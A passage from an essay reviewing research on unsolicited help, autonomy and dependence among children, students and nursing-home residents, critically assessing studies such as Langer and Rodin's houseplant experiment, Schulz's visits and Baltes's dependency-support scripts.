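The comparison group is a bigger problem. Children in this group learned that a researcher had looked at their answers, half of them supposedly wrong, and decided they needed no help. This was a form of praise, and some of the difference between the groups may come from the confidence it gave them. The other children all learned that a researcher thought they needed help before they saw any hint or answer. If that was what discouraged them, it would explain why hints and answers had such similar effects. The largest difference in the table was in how much help children thought they needed, and it may mostly reflect children believing what they had just heard.

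People who call indirect help empowering usually mean that a hint leaves someone better able to do the task next time and makes her feel more capable than the answer would. The museum experiments did not test whether hints improved children's performance on later puzzles. Hints probably do sometimes, since a child who has learned to count the shapes can count them again. But the experiments give reason to doubt that children feel more capable after a hint than after an answer, at least when they haven't asked for either. An older American experiment that Sierksma and Brummelman describe found that girls felt less smart and more upset after an answer than after a hint, though boys did not. It had no group without help, so it cannot show whether the hint also made girls feel worse than no help would have.

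None of the Dutch children had asked for help, and whether a person wanted help may matter more than which form it took. Sierksma and Brummelman leave this question for future research. If they are right about unsolicited help, the carer who volunteers his tip about starting from the bottom does better than one who grabs the cardigan, but he still lets the woman know he thinks she is struggling. He could avoid this by waiting until she asks, or by saying that the buttons are difficult when he gives the tip.

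### Reasons, feelings and choice

How the carer phrases things might matter too. In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) tested this on adults. They wanted to know how to get people to accept an important but dull activity as worth doing. They gave students the dull task of watching a computer screen and pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared. The experimenter gave only some students a reason for doing it, and acknowledged only to some that they might well find it boring. He told some what they "should" do, and used language that conveyed choice with others. Later he left the students alone for a while, free to carry on with the task or do something else.

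Students who had received at least two of the three kinds of support spent more of this free time on the task than students who had received one or none. Among students with more support, those who spent longer on the task tended to report feeling freer and enjoying it more. Among students with little support, this relation was reversed, which Deci and colleagues interpret as introjection, or pressure from within.

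So two people can do the same thing with nobody watching, and one may feel free while the other feels pressured. This is probably the experiment's most useful finding for anyone who has to judge care from the outside. Counting how many mornings a resident puts on her cardigan without prompting would not tell us whether she feels free or pressured.

The experiment supports three of the five behaviours on Reeve's list: giving reasons, avoiding controlling language and accepting complaints. But its main result compares students who had two or three kinds of support with students who had fewer, so it doesn't show how much each kind contributed. A carer with time for only one sentence can't learn from it whether to explain that the dining room is cold or agree that the buttons are maddening.

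The experiment also defines success in an uncomfortable way, since the students who responded best were the ones who willingly kept doing what the experimenter wanted. One could read the results as advice on getting people to do tedious things without complaint. Giving reasons, sympathising and saying "it's up to you" are respectful only if the reasons are true and the woman could say no. A persuasive carer could do all three after already deciding what the woman was going to wear.

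### Willing and reluctant helpers

Weinstein and Ryan (2010), in *When Helping Helps*, examined how a helper's motive affects the recipient. In their third study, 17 recipients had helpers who said they were helping willingly, 21 had helpers who said they felt pressured, and 22 had no help. Recipients with willing helpers ended up in a better mood and felt closer to their helpers than recipients with pressured helpers did.

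These results don't establish that willingness caused the difference. The helpers reported their own motives and were not assigned them, so the willing helpers may also have been friendlier or better at the task. They also gave more help, averaging 7.8 answers compared with 4.9 from the pressured helpers, and the extra answers could have made recipients more cheerful regardless of the helpers' motives.

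Weinstein and Ryan's fourth study partly solves this problem by influencing the helpers' motives instead of relying on the ones they already had. Recipients again did better with willing helpers, so differences in the helpers' personalities are a much less likely explanation. But *Perceived Autonomous Help and Recipients' Well-Being* (Takebe and Murata, 2017) points out that neither study controlled how much the helpers helped or how they behaved towards recipients. This need not concern a nursing home manager, who has good reason to look for willing carers if they do more and are better company. But we still don't know from these studies whether the motive matters apart from its effects on what the helper does.

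Takebe and Murata tested this with a fictitious helper. Each participant, a Japanese student, was copying 1,000 letters of the alphabet onto ten sheets of paper and believed that a partner was proofreading in another room. After five minutes the experimenter left, then returned and said that the partner had already finished. She told half of the students that the partner had said he or she wanted to help, and the other half that the researchers had decided to ask the partner for help. With the student's agreement, she then took three sheets away. Because the partner didn't exist, the help was the same in both groups.

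On average, the partner's supposed motive had no significant effect on the students' good moods, bad moods or self-esteem, but it seemed to matter to some of them. Before the experiment, the students had said how much they worried about returning the favour when someone gave them a gift. Those who worried a lot reported less negative feeling after willing help (about 2.0 on a seven-point scale) than after help that the researchers had requested (about 3.0). Students who cared little about closeness to others reported lower self-esteem after willing help (about 3.2 out of 5) than after requested help (about 3.7), although this difference was not quite statistically significant.

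I would not build much on these subgroups if I were running a nursing home, and neither should anyone else.

The analysis included only 35 students, so each subgroup was tiny. The "willing" partner also did not seem very willing. Students rated how far the partner had acted on his or her own will on a scale from 1 to 8, and the average was 3.9 after willing help and 1.7 after requested help. The experiment therefore compared a lukewarm helper with a reluctant one, and a more enthusiastic helper might have had more effect. Still, it leaves open the possibility that most of the benefit in Weinstein and Ryan's studies came from what willing helpers did.

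Takebe and Murata suggest that helpers could tell people who care little about closeness that the help was not the helper's own idea. If that is false, the helper is lying to make someone easier to help, and a small rise in that person's self-esteem would not make the lie respectful.

Weinstein and colleagues described the motives much more vividly, and their readers felt more grateful to willing helpers. In their first study, 80 students imagined being in four kinds of difficulty, such as being lost in a strange city in the evening. In one version of that story, a woman gives directions because she cares about the lost person and wants to help. In the other, she does it because she would feel like a bad person if she didn't. The willing helper is also the more caring one, so readers may have been responding to her care rather than her willingness. Their third study took into account how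 empathetic the helper seemed, the cost and value of the help, and how similar the helper was to the reader, and willingness still predicted gratitude. However, these students were imagining how they would feel, and they were told about the helper's motives, which recipients rarely are.

Recipients can still draw conclusions from what they do know. Weinstein and colleagues describe experiments by Wild and others in 1997, in which people learned a skill from someone presented as either a volunteer or a paid teacher. Those whose teacher was presented as paid were less interested in learning the skill and enjoyed it less. Nursing home residents already know that nearly all their helpers are paid, so they presumably judge a carer's willingness by other signs, such as sighing.

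### Why helpers take over or give orders

Pressure on helpers can also change how they treat the people they are helping. *Effects of Performance Standards on Teaching Styles* (Deci, Spiegel and colleagues, 1982) reports the experiment Reeve describes, in which teachers became more controlling when researchers held them responsible for their students' results. These teachers talked more, gave more commands and criticism, and allowed less choice.

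Nobody had asked these teachers to be controlling. They had only been given a stake in the result, and giving orders must have seemed the quickest way to secure it. If carers react in the same way, a nursing home could make its staff more controlling, without changing their training, by holding them responsible for having everyone dressed by half past eight. Telling those carers to be more patient might then do little good if the deadline stayed in place.

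Parents may also take over because they see little value in letting the child do the task. Shachnai, Asaba and colleagues (2024), in *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting*, asked 77 American parents of four- and five-year-olds about a range of tasks. Parents said that they took over less when they thought the child could learn more, and they mostly thought this about academic tasks. In two experiments with 140 participants, the researchers then described an everyday task, getting dressed, to some parents as an opportunity to learn. These parents took over less, whether the opportunity was described as big or small. Leonard and Shachnai, in *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood*, put the reduction at 50%.

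That is a large effect for a few words, and it suggests that many parents take over without thinking much about it. Some may also misjudge what their children can do. Leonard and Shachnai report that parents underestimated preschoolers' abilities on 43% of tasks. A parent who always does up a child's zip, thinking she can't do it herself, will not easily discover the mistake.

These experiments suggest paying attention to what helpers think they are there to achieve. The teachers became more controlling when they had to produce a result, and the parents held back when they saw some value in the child's own attempt. For the woman with the cardigan, though, the fact that she is in the middle of doing it is a better reason for her carer to wait than anything she might learn.

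### Brief help from strangers

Most of the people in these experiments received help for a few minutes from someone they did not know. The first museum experiment took 15 to 20 minutes, and each child received at most one answer or hint after the practice puzzle. A carer helps the same person every morning for years, which could make the effects larger if small discouragements add up. It could also make them smaller, because a resident who knows her carer well has better evidence of what he thinks of her than one hurried morning, and may not take it personally when he reaches for a button.

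The researchers also measured the effects almost immediately. Children who avoid hard puzzles just after receiving a hint may choose them again the next day, but none of these experiments followed people long enough to find out. Leonard and Shachnai say they have yet to report how taking over affects children's persistence in the long term.

Age matters as well. Children and students spend much of their time finding out what they are good at, often from people whose job is to assess them, so they have reason to treat unsolicited help as a judgment of their ability. An old woman who has known for decades that she can button a cardigan may not know how quickly she is losing the ability, and a carer who steps in might frighten her more than he would a child, or might just be a relief. Culture could make a difference too. Sierksma and Brummelman warn that their results come from Dutch children,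 who grow up in a country that prizes self-reliance, and may not hold where people expect to depend on one another.

In a similar experiment, researchers gave nursing-home residents a jigsaw and compared those whom staff helped with those whom staff only encouraged.

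## Trials in nursing homes

In *Induced disability in nursing home patients*, Avorn and Langer (1982) randomly divided 72 residents into three groups. All the residents tried a simple jigsaw twice. Between the two attempts, one group practised with someone who helped them do it, a second practised with someone who only encouraged them, and the researchers left the third alone. The helped group did worse the second time, the encouraged group improved, and the third group's results fell between the other two.

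The residents who got help had less practice at doing the jigsaw themselves, which could explain why they improved less than the others, but not why they got worse. They may have lost confidence, or they may have been waiting for somebody to step in, as the children with the box may have been. The encouraged residents had company too, so company can't have been the problem.

This trial comes closer than any other to the case of the woman with the cardigan, and it is easier to interpret than most of the research that follows because Avorn and Langer assigned individual residents at random. However, the trial was short, and it used a jigsaw, which isn't a daily necessity like dressing. It shows that help can make residents temporarily worse at a task they had just been doing, but not whether years of help with dressing make people lose the ability to dress.

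### Two talks and a houseplant

Langer was already well known for a more ambitious experiment, which changed how a nursing home treated its residents in general. Langer and Rodin suspected that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost nothing to decide, and that giving them decisions to make might therefore reverse some of the damage (*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, 1976).

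The experiment involved 91 residents on two floors of a home in Connecticut. The administrator held a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time, and they should tell the staff if they wanted something changed. They could also pick a houseplant to look after and choose which of two evenings to see a film. On the second floor, the administrator said that the staff were responsible for making the home a place where residents could be happy. These residents also got a plant, but the nurses would water it, and the staff would choose which evening they saw the film.

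Both floors therefore received much the same things, and differed mainly in who made the decisions and who watered the plants. The design somewhat resembles the experiment in which two dogs received the same shocks but only one could stop them, although here the events were pleasant and the residents also heard a speech.

Three weeks later, Langer and Rodin found that the fourth-floor residents were happier, more alert and more active than those on the second floor. Among them, 93% had improved overall, compared with 21% on the second floor, and about 48% said they felt happier, compared with 25%. More of them went to the film, although attendance from the two floors had been similar a month earlier. When the home held a competition to guess the number of jelly beans in a jar, ten people from the fourth floor entered and one from the second.

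The change in happiness was smaller than these percentages might suggest. According to the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the average happiness score rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. The fourth-floor residents were already slightly happier than the second-floor residents before the talks. These scores cover only 45 of the 91 residents.

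Residents on the fourth floor did not report a significantly greater increase in how much control they had, which is surprising if control was what made them livelier. They may have found the question confusing, or they may have become livelier because they enjoyed having a plant to water and an administrator who seemed interested in their opinions. Langer and Rodin changed all these things at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

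The second floor is also an odd comparison group because its residents received a talk of their own, in which the administrator told them explicitly that their happiness was the staff's job. Nurses' ratings of these residents fell over the three weeks, so part of the difference between the floors may reflect harm from that talk.

### Why it matters that they assigned whole floors

Langer and Rodin picked two floors with similar residents and chose at random which floor would get which treatment, rather than assigning each resident separately. They did this because residents on the same floor talk to each other. If both treatments had been used on one floor, residents whose plants the nurses watered would soon have found out that their neighbours had been given more say.

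The disadvantage is that any other difference between the floors could have affected the results. In *Hotels and houseplants*, Hall suggests that one floor may have had more sunshine, windows that opened, or kinder and better-trained staff. He also wonders whether fitter residents lived higher up because they could manage the stairs. This last idea is less convincing, because Langer and Rodin chose the floors for their similarity and compared how much residents changed, which allows for initial differences. But the comparison doesn't allow for events during the study. If a popular nurse had left the second floor in the second week, its residents would have become less cheerful whatever the administrator had said.

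Assigning whole floors also makes 91 residents count for fewer. People who share nurses, meals and infections tend to do well or badly together, so each additional resident on a floor provides less new information than a resident from somewhere else would. Statisticians calculate how much larger a study has to be to make up for this:

design effect = 1 + (residents per cluster − 1) × intraclass correlation

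A cluster is a floor or a home, and the intraclass correlation is the share of the variation between residents that comes from differences between clusters. Kerse, Peri and colleagues planned their New Zealand trial (*Does a functional activity programme improve function, quality of life, and falls*, 2008) using an intraclass correlation of 0.02. Even this small correlation gave a design effect of 1.44, raising the number of residents needed in each group from 132 to 190. With the same correlation and about 45 residents on each floor, the design effect in the Connecticut study would be about 1.9, and its 91 residents would provide as much statistical information as about 48 independent residents.

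Even this is generous. The formula helps when each group has several clusters, because researchers can then see how much floors differ under the same treatment. With one floor per treatment, they cannot separate the effect of the talk from the effect of living on that floor.

### The deaths and the correction

Rodin and Langer went back after 18 months. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more highly. On that floor, 7 of 47 residents (15%) had died, compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. The death rate for the whole home had been 25% in the 18 months before the experiment.

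The study became famous because a houseplant and a short talk had apparently halved the death rate, which few medicines for old people can do. Rodin and Langer reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in death rates. A z-score compares a difference with what chance alone would typically produce. If the treatment did nothing, a score this high would come up in only about one in 600 studies.

The number was wrong, and a short correction the following year changed it to 1.73 and described the result as "only marginally significant". If the talks made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 8 times in 100, so the result misses the usual threshold of 5 in 100. Few people noticed the correction. McKnight's, a trade publication for care providers, repeated a count of 848 scholarly citations for the plant study and six for the correction.

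The count came from James Coyne, an emeritus professor of psychology at the University of Pennsylvania and probably the study's harshest critic. He thinks the effect on deaths was likely spurious from the start and that the correction eliminated it. Hall also concludes that there was no true effect on mortality.

That claim goes further than the data support, because a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no effect. If we ignore the problem of the floors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 32 percentage points fewer deaths on the fourth floor to about 2 points more. The study was therefore too small to distinguish a very large benefit from none at all. If three fewer people had died on the second floor, hardly anyone would have remarked on the difference. The problem of the floors is also more serious for deaths than for happiness, because one bad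 winter infection on the second floor could account for several deaths.

In 2014, Stuart McKelvie, a psychologist at Bishop's University in Quebec who had taught the study for years, defended it on a mailing list for psychology teachers. He wrote that he had reread both papers and still saw no serious errors. He pointed out that the raters did not know which treatment each resident had received, and that Rodin and Langer had been surprised by the deaths and admitted that they did not know everything about the patients. When he asked whether he had missed any serious criticisms, one member replied with a link to Coyne's and another with a link to the correction.

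McKelvie's point about the raters is good, but perhaps weaker than it sounds. Nurses on the second floor were watering everyone's plants, so even if they didn't know the study's purpose, they presumably knew that something was going on. The jelly-bean competition is better evidence in this respect, because nobody had to judge whether a resident had entered. The fairest reading is probably that residents on the fourth floor became livelier for a few weeks, that the choices they were given are a likely reason, and that nobody knows whether those choices helped them live longer.

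Coyne has a more ordinary explanation for any physical benefit: looking after plants or pets changes what people do each day. Tim Mullaney, the McKnight's writer, noticed how much he had to stoop and reach when watering a friend's plants. If the benefit came from exercise, a resident ordered to water a plant she disliked would have benefited as much as one who had chosen it. This would matter a lot for the theory, but residents have a right to arrange their own rooms either way.

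### A bird feeder and a second attempt

Banziger and Roush ran a similar experiment with 40 residents of a home in Ohio, and added a group who heard no talk. The responsibility group heard that they should make their own decisions, and each of them looked after a bird feeder at the window. The dependency group heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)* gives the average happiness scores two weeks before the talks and three weeks after. Residents rated their own happiness on a seven-point scale, and staff rated the residents' happiness on a ten-point scale.

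| Group | Residents' own ratings | Staff ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility talk and bird feeder | 4.07, then 5.42 | 5.86, then 7.43 |
| Dependency talk | 3.61, then 3.69 | 4.92, then 5.84 |
| No talk | 3.83, then 3.67 | 4.50, then 6.25 |

The residents' ratings suggest that the responsibility talk and the bird feeder did some good, and that the dependency talk did no harm. This makes it less likely that the difference in Connecticut came mainly from the second-floor talk. But the staff thought that the residents who heard no talk improved slightly more than those with bird feeders. Perhaps the staff rated more generously the second time, or perhaps everyone in the home was doing better by then. If the experiment had lacked this third group, researchers would have credited the bird feeders with an improvement that also occurred without them.

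*Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes another variation, with 14 residents in each group. Residents who heard about personal control and had real opportunities to exercise it had higher perceived competence and self-esteem afterward than those who heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. The result adds only a little support, because the groups were small and the talk more or less told people they were competent.

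### Visits that residents could control

Richard Schulz tested control more precisely, using visits from students, which residents probably valued more than a plant. In *Effects of control and predictability on the physical and psychological well-being of the institutionalized aged* (1976), he randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups, three of which received visits over about two months. Residents in the first group decided how often the student came and for how long. Those in the second had no say but knew in advance when the student would come and for how long. The third group's visits were unannounced, and the fourth group had no visits.

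By the end, residents who controlled the visits had better health and mood than those who had random visits or none. But so did residents who only knew when to expect a visit, and Schulz found no clear difference between these two groups.

This result counts against the view that control itself is what matters. A resident who decides when her visitor comes also knows when to expect him, and in this experiment that predictability seems to have been enough. Residents in the second group could do nothing to make a visit more or less likely, and they still benefited. Knowing the day of a visit let them look forward to it, and they didn't have to stay in on other days in case somebody came. With about ten people in each group, though, Schulz could easily have missed a modest extra benefit from control.

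This suggests that the carer with the cardigan may do the woman some good by telling her he will be back in ten minutes, even if she had no part in choosing the time. Telling her would not be the same as letting her decide. Residents might be fairly content in a home that kept them well informed about a timetable none of them had agreed to.

### What happened when the visits stopped

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up with the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the visits ended (*Long-term effects of control and predictability-enhancing interventions*, 1978). They found no lasting benefit. The two groups that had gained from the visits, those who controlled them and those who could predict them, declined sharply after the study ended, while residents who had received random visits or none stayed about the same.

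So the residents who had received the most from the study were the ones who declined when it ended. Part of their decline may have been a return to normal, since people who have improved have further to fall. The groups were also very small and the residents old, so one or two illnesses could change an average. But even if residents only went back to how they had been, the visits did no lasting good.

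Schulz and Hanusa suggested that Schulz's residents declined, while Rodin and Langer's apparently continued to do well, because the two groups explained their good fortune differently. The administrator in Connecticut had told residents that they were capable of running their own lives, which they could go on believing after the researchers left. The residents in Schulz's study controlled only a student's visits, and could see that this control depended on the student. This explanation fits the 1978 revision of helplessness theory. A simpler difference is that the visits ended, while the Connecticut residents kept their plants.

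Schulz and Hanusa regarded the decline as an ethical problem as well as a theoretical one. Researchers who give residents control over something that matters to them, then withdraw it after collecting their data, may leave the residents worse off than if the study had never taken place. Schulz and Hanusa therefore held that researchers must consider how such a study will end before they start it, including whether residents will have anything to replace it.

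Care homes have the same problem whenever a good carer leaves. A woman used to a carer who waits while she does her buttons may mind being hurried by the next one more than she would have before. This suggests that homes should be wary of short-lived schemes to give residents more say, especially those that depend on a grant or one enthusiastic member of staff. The risk of later disappointment doesn't justify hurrying residents now, just as Schulz's results don't justify withholding visits.

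### A trial in 41 homes

The experiments described so far were small. Kerse and colleagues followed 682 residents of 41 New Zealand homes for a year. They assigned whole homes at random, as Langer and Rodin had assigned floors, but each group had enough homes to allow for differences between homes. Residents were 84 years old on average and needed help with at least two everyday activities, but could mostly walk and feed themselves.

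In the homes with the programme, a specialist nurse helped each resident choose a goal the resident cared about. The nurse worked out which movements the goal required and built them into the resident's day. A resident who wanted to go out to the garden alone but had trouble getting up from a chair might stand up and sit down five times, twice a day, and do more as her legs got stronger. The nurse put the plan on the wall of the resident's room and trained the care assistants to carry it out. Residents in the other homes had their usual care and two social visits.

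The programme had no overall effect on how well residents functioned, their quality of life or how often they fell. By the end of the year, about 17% of the residents in the programme had died or moved to a higher level of care, compared with 13% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Residents with normal cognition may have benefited slightly. Their scores for basic leg function fell from 48.8 to 47.7 over the year, while those of similar residents in the other homes fell from 49.5 to 46.5. Kerse and colleagues doubted that this difference mattered in practice, and it was one of only two among many measurements that favoured the programme.

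Residents with impaired cognition did not benefit, and more of them had marked symptoms of depression than similar residents who received only the social visits. Kerse and colleagues had planned to check whether the effects depended on cognition, but depression was a secondary outcome, so this finding should be treated with some caution, like the small benefit to the others. If it is real, a plausible explanation is that residents who had forgotten agreeing to a goal experienced the exercises as orders from a care assistant, and that several failed attempts to get out of a chair each day may have reminded them of what they had lost. Help meant to support their autonomy would then have become controlling without anyone intending it.

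Low participation could explain the programme's poor results. The nurses reported that 44% of residents did few or no activity sessions, and staff filled in fewer than half of the checklists. However, residents who did more of the exercises did not appear to improve more, although the records were too incomplete to be sure. An earlier, smaller trial of the same approach had been successful, which suggests that it may work under favourable conditions but less well when ordinary staff have to fit it around their other duties. Some residents needed up to 15 minutes of close supervision twice a day, which is a lot of time for an assistant who has many other residents to dress.

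Whether the programme succeeded also depends on what counts as success. More than half of the residents in it, 187 of 330, achieved their goals. Residents in the programme were no more likely than the others to improve in function, which counts against it on the trial's own terms. But if a woman wanted to get to the garden and now gets there, she has what she wanted, whatever her score for leg function. Kerse and colleagues were trying to increase independence, and their trial doesn't show whether residents felt that their lives were more their own.

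### Reablement and person-centred care

Reablement and function-focused care have similar aims. Reablement is a period of support, usually in a person's own home, that helps them get back to doing everyday things after an illness or a decline. Function-focused care asks staff to let people do as much of their own washing, dressing and moving about as they can. In both, a carer helping someone put on a cardigan would normally be expected to wait before stepping in.

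The results have been uneven. Rooijackers and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a reablement training program for homecare staff on older adults' sedentary behavior*, compared Dutch home-care teams trained in this way with teams that carried on as usual. A year later, clients of the two groups spent about the same amount of time sitting. Galik and colleagues (2014) tested function-focused care with residents who had dementia in four American nursing homes, and reported that they became more active and fell less. Four homes is a small sample, for the same reasons that two floors is, but the trial makes it harder to conclude from the New Zealand results that such programmes don't help people with dementia. Help that staff adapt to what a resident can manage while getting dressed may suit her better than a list of exercises on the wall.

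None of these larger trials really repeated Langer and Rodin's experiment. They tried to get residents to do more for themselves, whereas Langer and Rodin tried to let them decide more, and a resident can do either without the other. The disappointing result in New Zealand is therefore a reason not to expect much from organised exercise in ordinary homes, but it is little evidence on whether residents should choose their film night. It also shows the need for caution about promising results from a few dozen people. The short-term gains in mood and activity have at least appeared in several small studies, unlike the effect on deaths.

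Person-centred care, which arranges the day around each resident's preferences, is closer to what Langer and Rodin had in mind. *Impact of Person-Centered Care on Nursing Home Mental Health* describes the pre-pandemic research as mixed but increasingly positive, with the better-designed studies finding improved quality of life and less depression where homes adopted the approach thoroughly. It also reports that residents were more cheerful, engaged and sociable in homes that practised more of it. Those homes may also have had more money or more staff, and a home with enough carers can let residents take their time getting dressed.

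## Observations of everyday care

The trials measured the effects of changes that researchers made in a home, not what carers ordinarily do. The psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied ordinary care by having observers record what a resident did and what the carer did next.

### Recording care as a sequence

An observer would class the woman with the cardigan as acting independently while she works on a button, and dependently if she sits with the cardigan in her lap and waits. If the carer praises her for trying, that is classed as independence-supportive. Putting the cardigan on her is dependence-supportive, and carrying on making the bed is no response. "Supportive" here means only that the response encourages that kind of behaviour, so a carer who refuses to help and tells her to try harder encourages independence but does not support her autonomy.

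Researchers then compare how often a response follows a particular act with how often it occurs in general, a method known as sequential lag analysis. Suppose an observer records 100 acts by the woman, and the carer steps in after 40 of them. If he steps in after 30 of her 40 dependent acts (75%) and 10 of her 60 independent ones (17%), he is more likely than usual to help after a dependent act. If he stepped in after 40% of each kind, his help would not depend on which kind of act she had just done, even if he helped often.

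*Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) examined how staff responded when residents did or didn't look after themselves during morning care. This study and later ones found two patterns, which Baltes called scripts. In the dependency-support script, staff promptly give help and attention to a resident who acts dependently. In the independence-ignore script, staff give little or no response to a resident who does something for herself.

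Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, observed 36 residents and 17 staff over 23 days. They recorded 1,428 acts, 563 by residents and 865 by staff. Residents most often acted independently, but staff most often supported dependence. Staff usually responded this way to dependent acts, and they also responded to independent acts more often by supporting dependence than by supporting independence. For example, if a woman was doing up her own buttons, a carer was more likely to step in than to encourage her.

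These counts average about 16 acts per resident over more than three weeks, so they describe the average resident and carer much better than they describe any particular pair. For example, some of the 17 staff may have been very good at waiting.

A larger study, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents* (1983), followed 40 residents for three 14-day periods, three months apart. Residents got a response most reliably when they needed help with self-care, such as washing or dressing. Dependent self-care brought support so regularly that the researchers called it continuous, while independent self-care brought no regular response. Outside self-care, residents who were constructively engaged got support intermittently, and those who were obstructive or doing nothing got no regular response.

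### What silence means

Barton and colleagues found that staff interfered with independence, whereas the 1983 researchers found that staff mostly ignored it. For the woman with the cardigan, this is the difference between a carer who takes over and one who leaves her to manage alone.

A carer who stands quietly by while a resident struggles with a button is following the recommendations in most of this research, and she may want to be left to do it herself. But an observer who records only what the carer says and does could easily classify him as ignoring her, because the record would look much the same if he had his back turned and hadn't noticed that she was dressing herself. Sequences of recorded behaviour show what usually follows what, but not what the carer was thinking or whether the resident wished he would say something.

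### Whether attention makes people dependent

Barton and colleagues inferred from their observations that staff directly reinforce dependent behaviour, making residents more likely to behave that way again. They thought something else must maintain independent behaviour, such as the satisfaction of doing things for oneself. The idea was reasonable, because earlier experiments had shown that residents' dependence could change when its consequences changed. But the observations show only that help followed dependence, not that it caused more dependence later.

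Differences between residents could produce the same sequence. Suppose one resident cannot lift her arms and always needs dressing, while her neighbour always dresses herself. If researchers pool the two women's records, dependence will regularly precede help and independence will not, even if neither woman has ever changed her behaviour because of how a carer responded. Researchers can also be misled by starting their record too late. If a carer walks in holding out a cardigan, a resident holds out her arms, and he puts it on her, a researcher who starts recording when she holds out her arms will conclude that the carer responded to her dependence, when in fact he prompted it.

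The 1983 researchers also found that residents' behaviour was very stable across the three occasions over six months, and that the patterns were similar however long people had lived in the home. This is puzzling, because if staff steadily train residents to be dependent, residents should become more dependent over six months, and those who have lived there for years should be more dependent than newcomers. Perhaps residents learn the routine in their first few weeks and keep to it, or perhaps those who became most dependent had died or moved elsewhere. But the simplest reading is that, once people have settled in, staff's daily responses maintain dependence more than they increase it.

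Residents also kept doing things for themselves although hardly anyone encouraged them. Most of them evidently had reasons of their own to get dressed.

### Older people at home

Shifts, fixed mealtimes or the number of people to dress might explain these patterns in nursing homes. Baltes and Wahl (1992), in *The dependency-support script in institutions*, therefore looked at older people living at home and found both patterns there too. The people around them responded promptly to dependent acts and mostly ignored independent ones.

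| Study | People observed | What followed dependent acts | What followed independent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and colleagues | 36 residents, 17 staff | Mostly support for dependence | Support for dependence more often than for independence |
| The 1983 study | 40 residents, three times | Continuous support | No regular response |
| Baltes and Wahl | Older people at home | Prompt attention | Mostly no response |

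The result suggests that institutions do not fully explain the patterns, although people who receive regular help at home are not typical of older people in general. Across the series of studies, Baltes found the patterns among family members as well as staff, among men and women, and among people in better and worse health.

### Dependence as a way to get company

Baltes argued that this kind of dependence differs from learned helplessness, in which nothing a person does makes any difference to what happens. In the homes Baltes observed, what residents did made a large difference, because they could get company by being dependent.

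Suppose that a carer sits down and chats on 80% of the mornings when the woman waits for him to dress her, and on 20% of the mornings when she starts by herself. The contingency between waiting and company is the difference between these rates, 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. For a dog in the yoked group, the contingency between pressing the panel and ending the shock was zero. Unlike the dog, the woman has learned, perhaps quite accurately, that her behaviour matters.

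The two explanations lead to different predictions. If she is helpless, she should be passive about most things and fail to notice when trying works. If she accepts help because it brings company, she should manage her buttons when no company is available or when someone will sit with her anyway. A carer could test this by visiting for ten minutes after breakfast every day, regardless of who had done up the cardigan, and seeing whether she then began dressing herself. The observers recorded sequences without altering them, so they could not tell which residents accepted help for the company.

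Baltes's argument is a convincing objection to treating every dependent resident as someone who has given up, but it is less convincing as a general explanation of why residents are dependent. Some surely let carers dress them because their fingers hurt, and would be glad if the carer talked less. The observers' categories do not show whether a resident enjoyed the company of a carer who chatted while hurrying her into her clothes.

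If Baltes is right about even some residents, though, dependence is not always a loss. A lonely woman who lets a carer button her clothes, and gets ten minutes of conversation with him as a result, may be better off, particularly if dressing herself never mattered much to her. If a programme taught the carer to stop dressing her, he would lose his reason to stay, and she would be lonelier even though she was more independent.

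The trade may still be unfair. She gets company only by acting less capable than she is, and she did not set those terms. Like having to dress before she gets breakfast, this gives her some control but does little for her autonomy. She might also lose the ability to dress through lack of practice, and would then be dependent whether or not anyone stayed to talk. The obvious remedy is for the carer to keep her company whether or not she needs help. That could cost a home more than teaching her to do up buttons, but it is closer to what she wants.

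### Time pressure and safety

The sequences do not show why carers respond as they do. The most obvious explanation is time. If the woman needs ten minutes to do up her cardigan and a carer can do it in one, he saves nine minutes by doing it himself, or 72 minutes if he has eight people to dress who each take as long. He may know that waiting would be better for them.

Time pressure could also explain why carers ignore independence. A carer with too much to do will naturally go to the resident who is still in her nightdress and leave alone the one who is managing. This is a sensible way to divide his attention, and it would produce both of Baltes's patterns even if he had no wish to make people dependent. But time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because saying "you're nearly there" takes two seconds. It also doesn't easily explain the findings at home, although relatives and visiting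 nurses can be in a hurry too.

Safety rules might also give staff a reason to step in too early rather than too late. A care home may have to explain a broken hip to an inspector and the resident's family, but nobody is likely to ask why a resident has stopped dressing herself. If safety rules were the main cause, staff should step in most when residents are walking or getting into a bath, and least when they are doing up buttons. An analysis that groups all self-care tasks together cannot test this.

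Baltes also found that the patterns were specific to old age. People who look after small children are also short of time and worried about accidents, so the difference suggests that carers' expectations of older people contribute to the patterns. A carer who assumes that a woman of eighty-five needs help will see her slow attempt to button her clothes as a failure. Relatives' affection and worry may have a similar effect, which surveys of overprotected patients examine more directly.

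### Training the staff

If staff help keep residents dependent, residents should become more independent when staff respond differently. Baltes and her colleagues tested this by training staff. The training changed how staff responded, and residents did significantly more for themselves.

This is the best evidence in the series that carers' responses matter, because the researchers changed those responses instead of only observing them. It also suggests that some residents could already do more than they had been doing. A few weeks of encouragement would not cure arthritis, so if a woman with arthritis starts buttoning her cardigan after her carer is trained, the arthritis was probably not the only thing that had been stopping her.

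The result is better evidence of what residents can do than of what training will achieve elsewhere. Staff who have just been trained and know that researchers are interested in them may behave unusually well for a while. Lack of time is also likely to be a problem, as it may have been in the New Zealand trial, because carers who have learned to wait still need enough time to do so.

The trainers also wanted residents to be more independent, and they measured success by counting independent acts. That count would rise whether residents were delighted to dress themselves again or felt that their carers had become less kind.

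### Psychological needs during morning care

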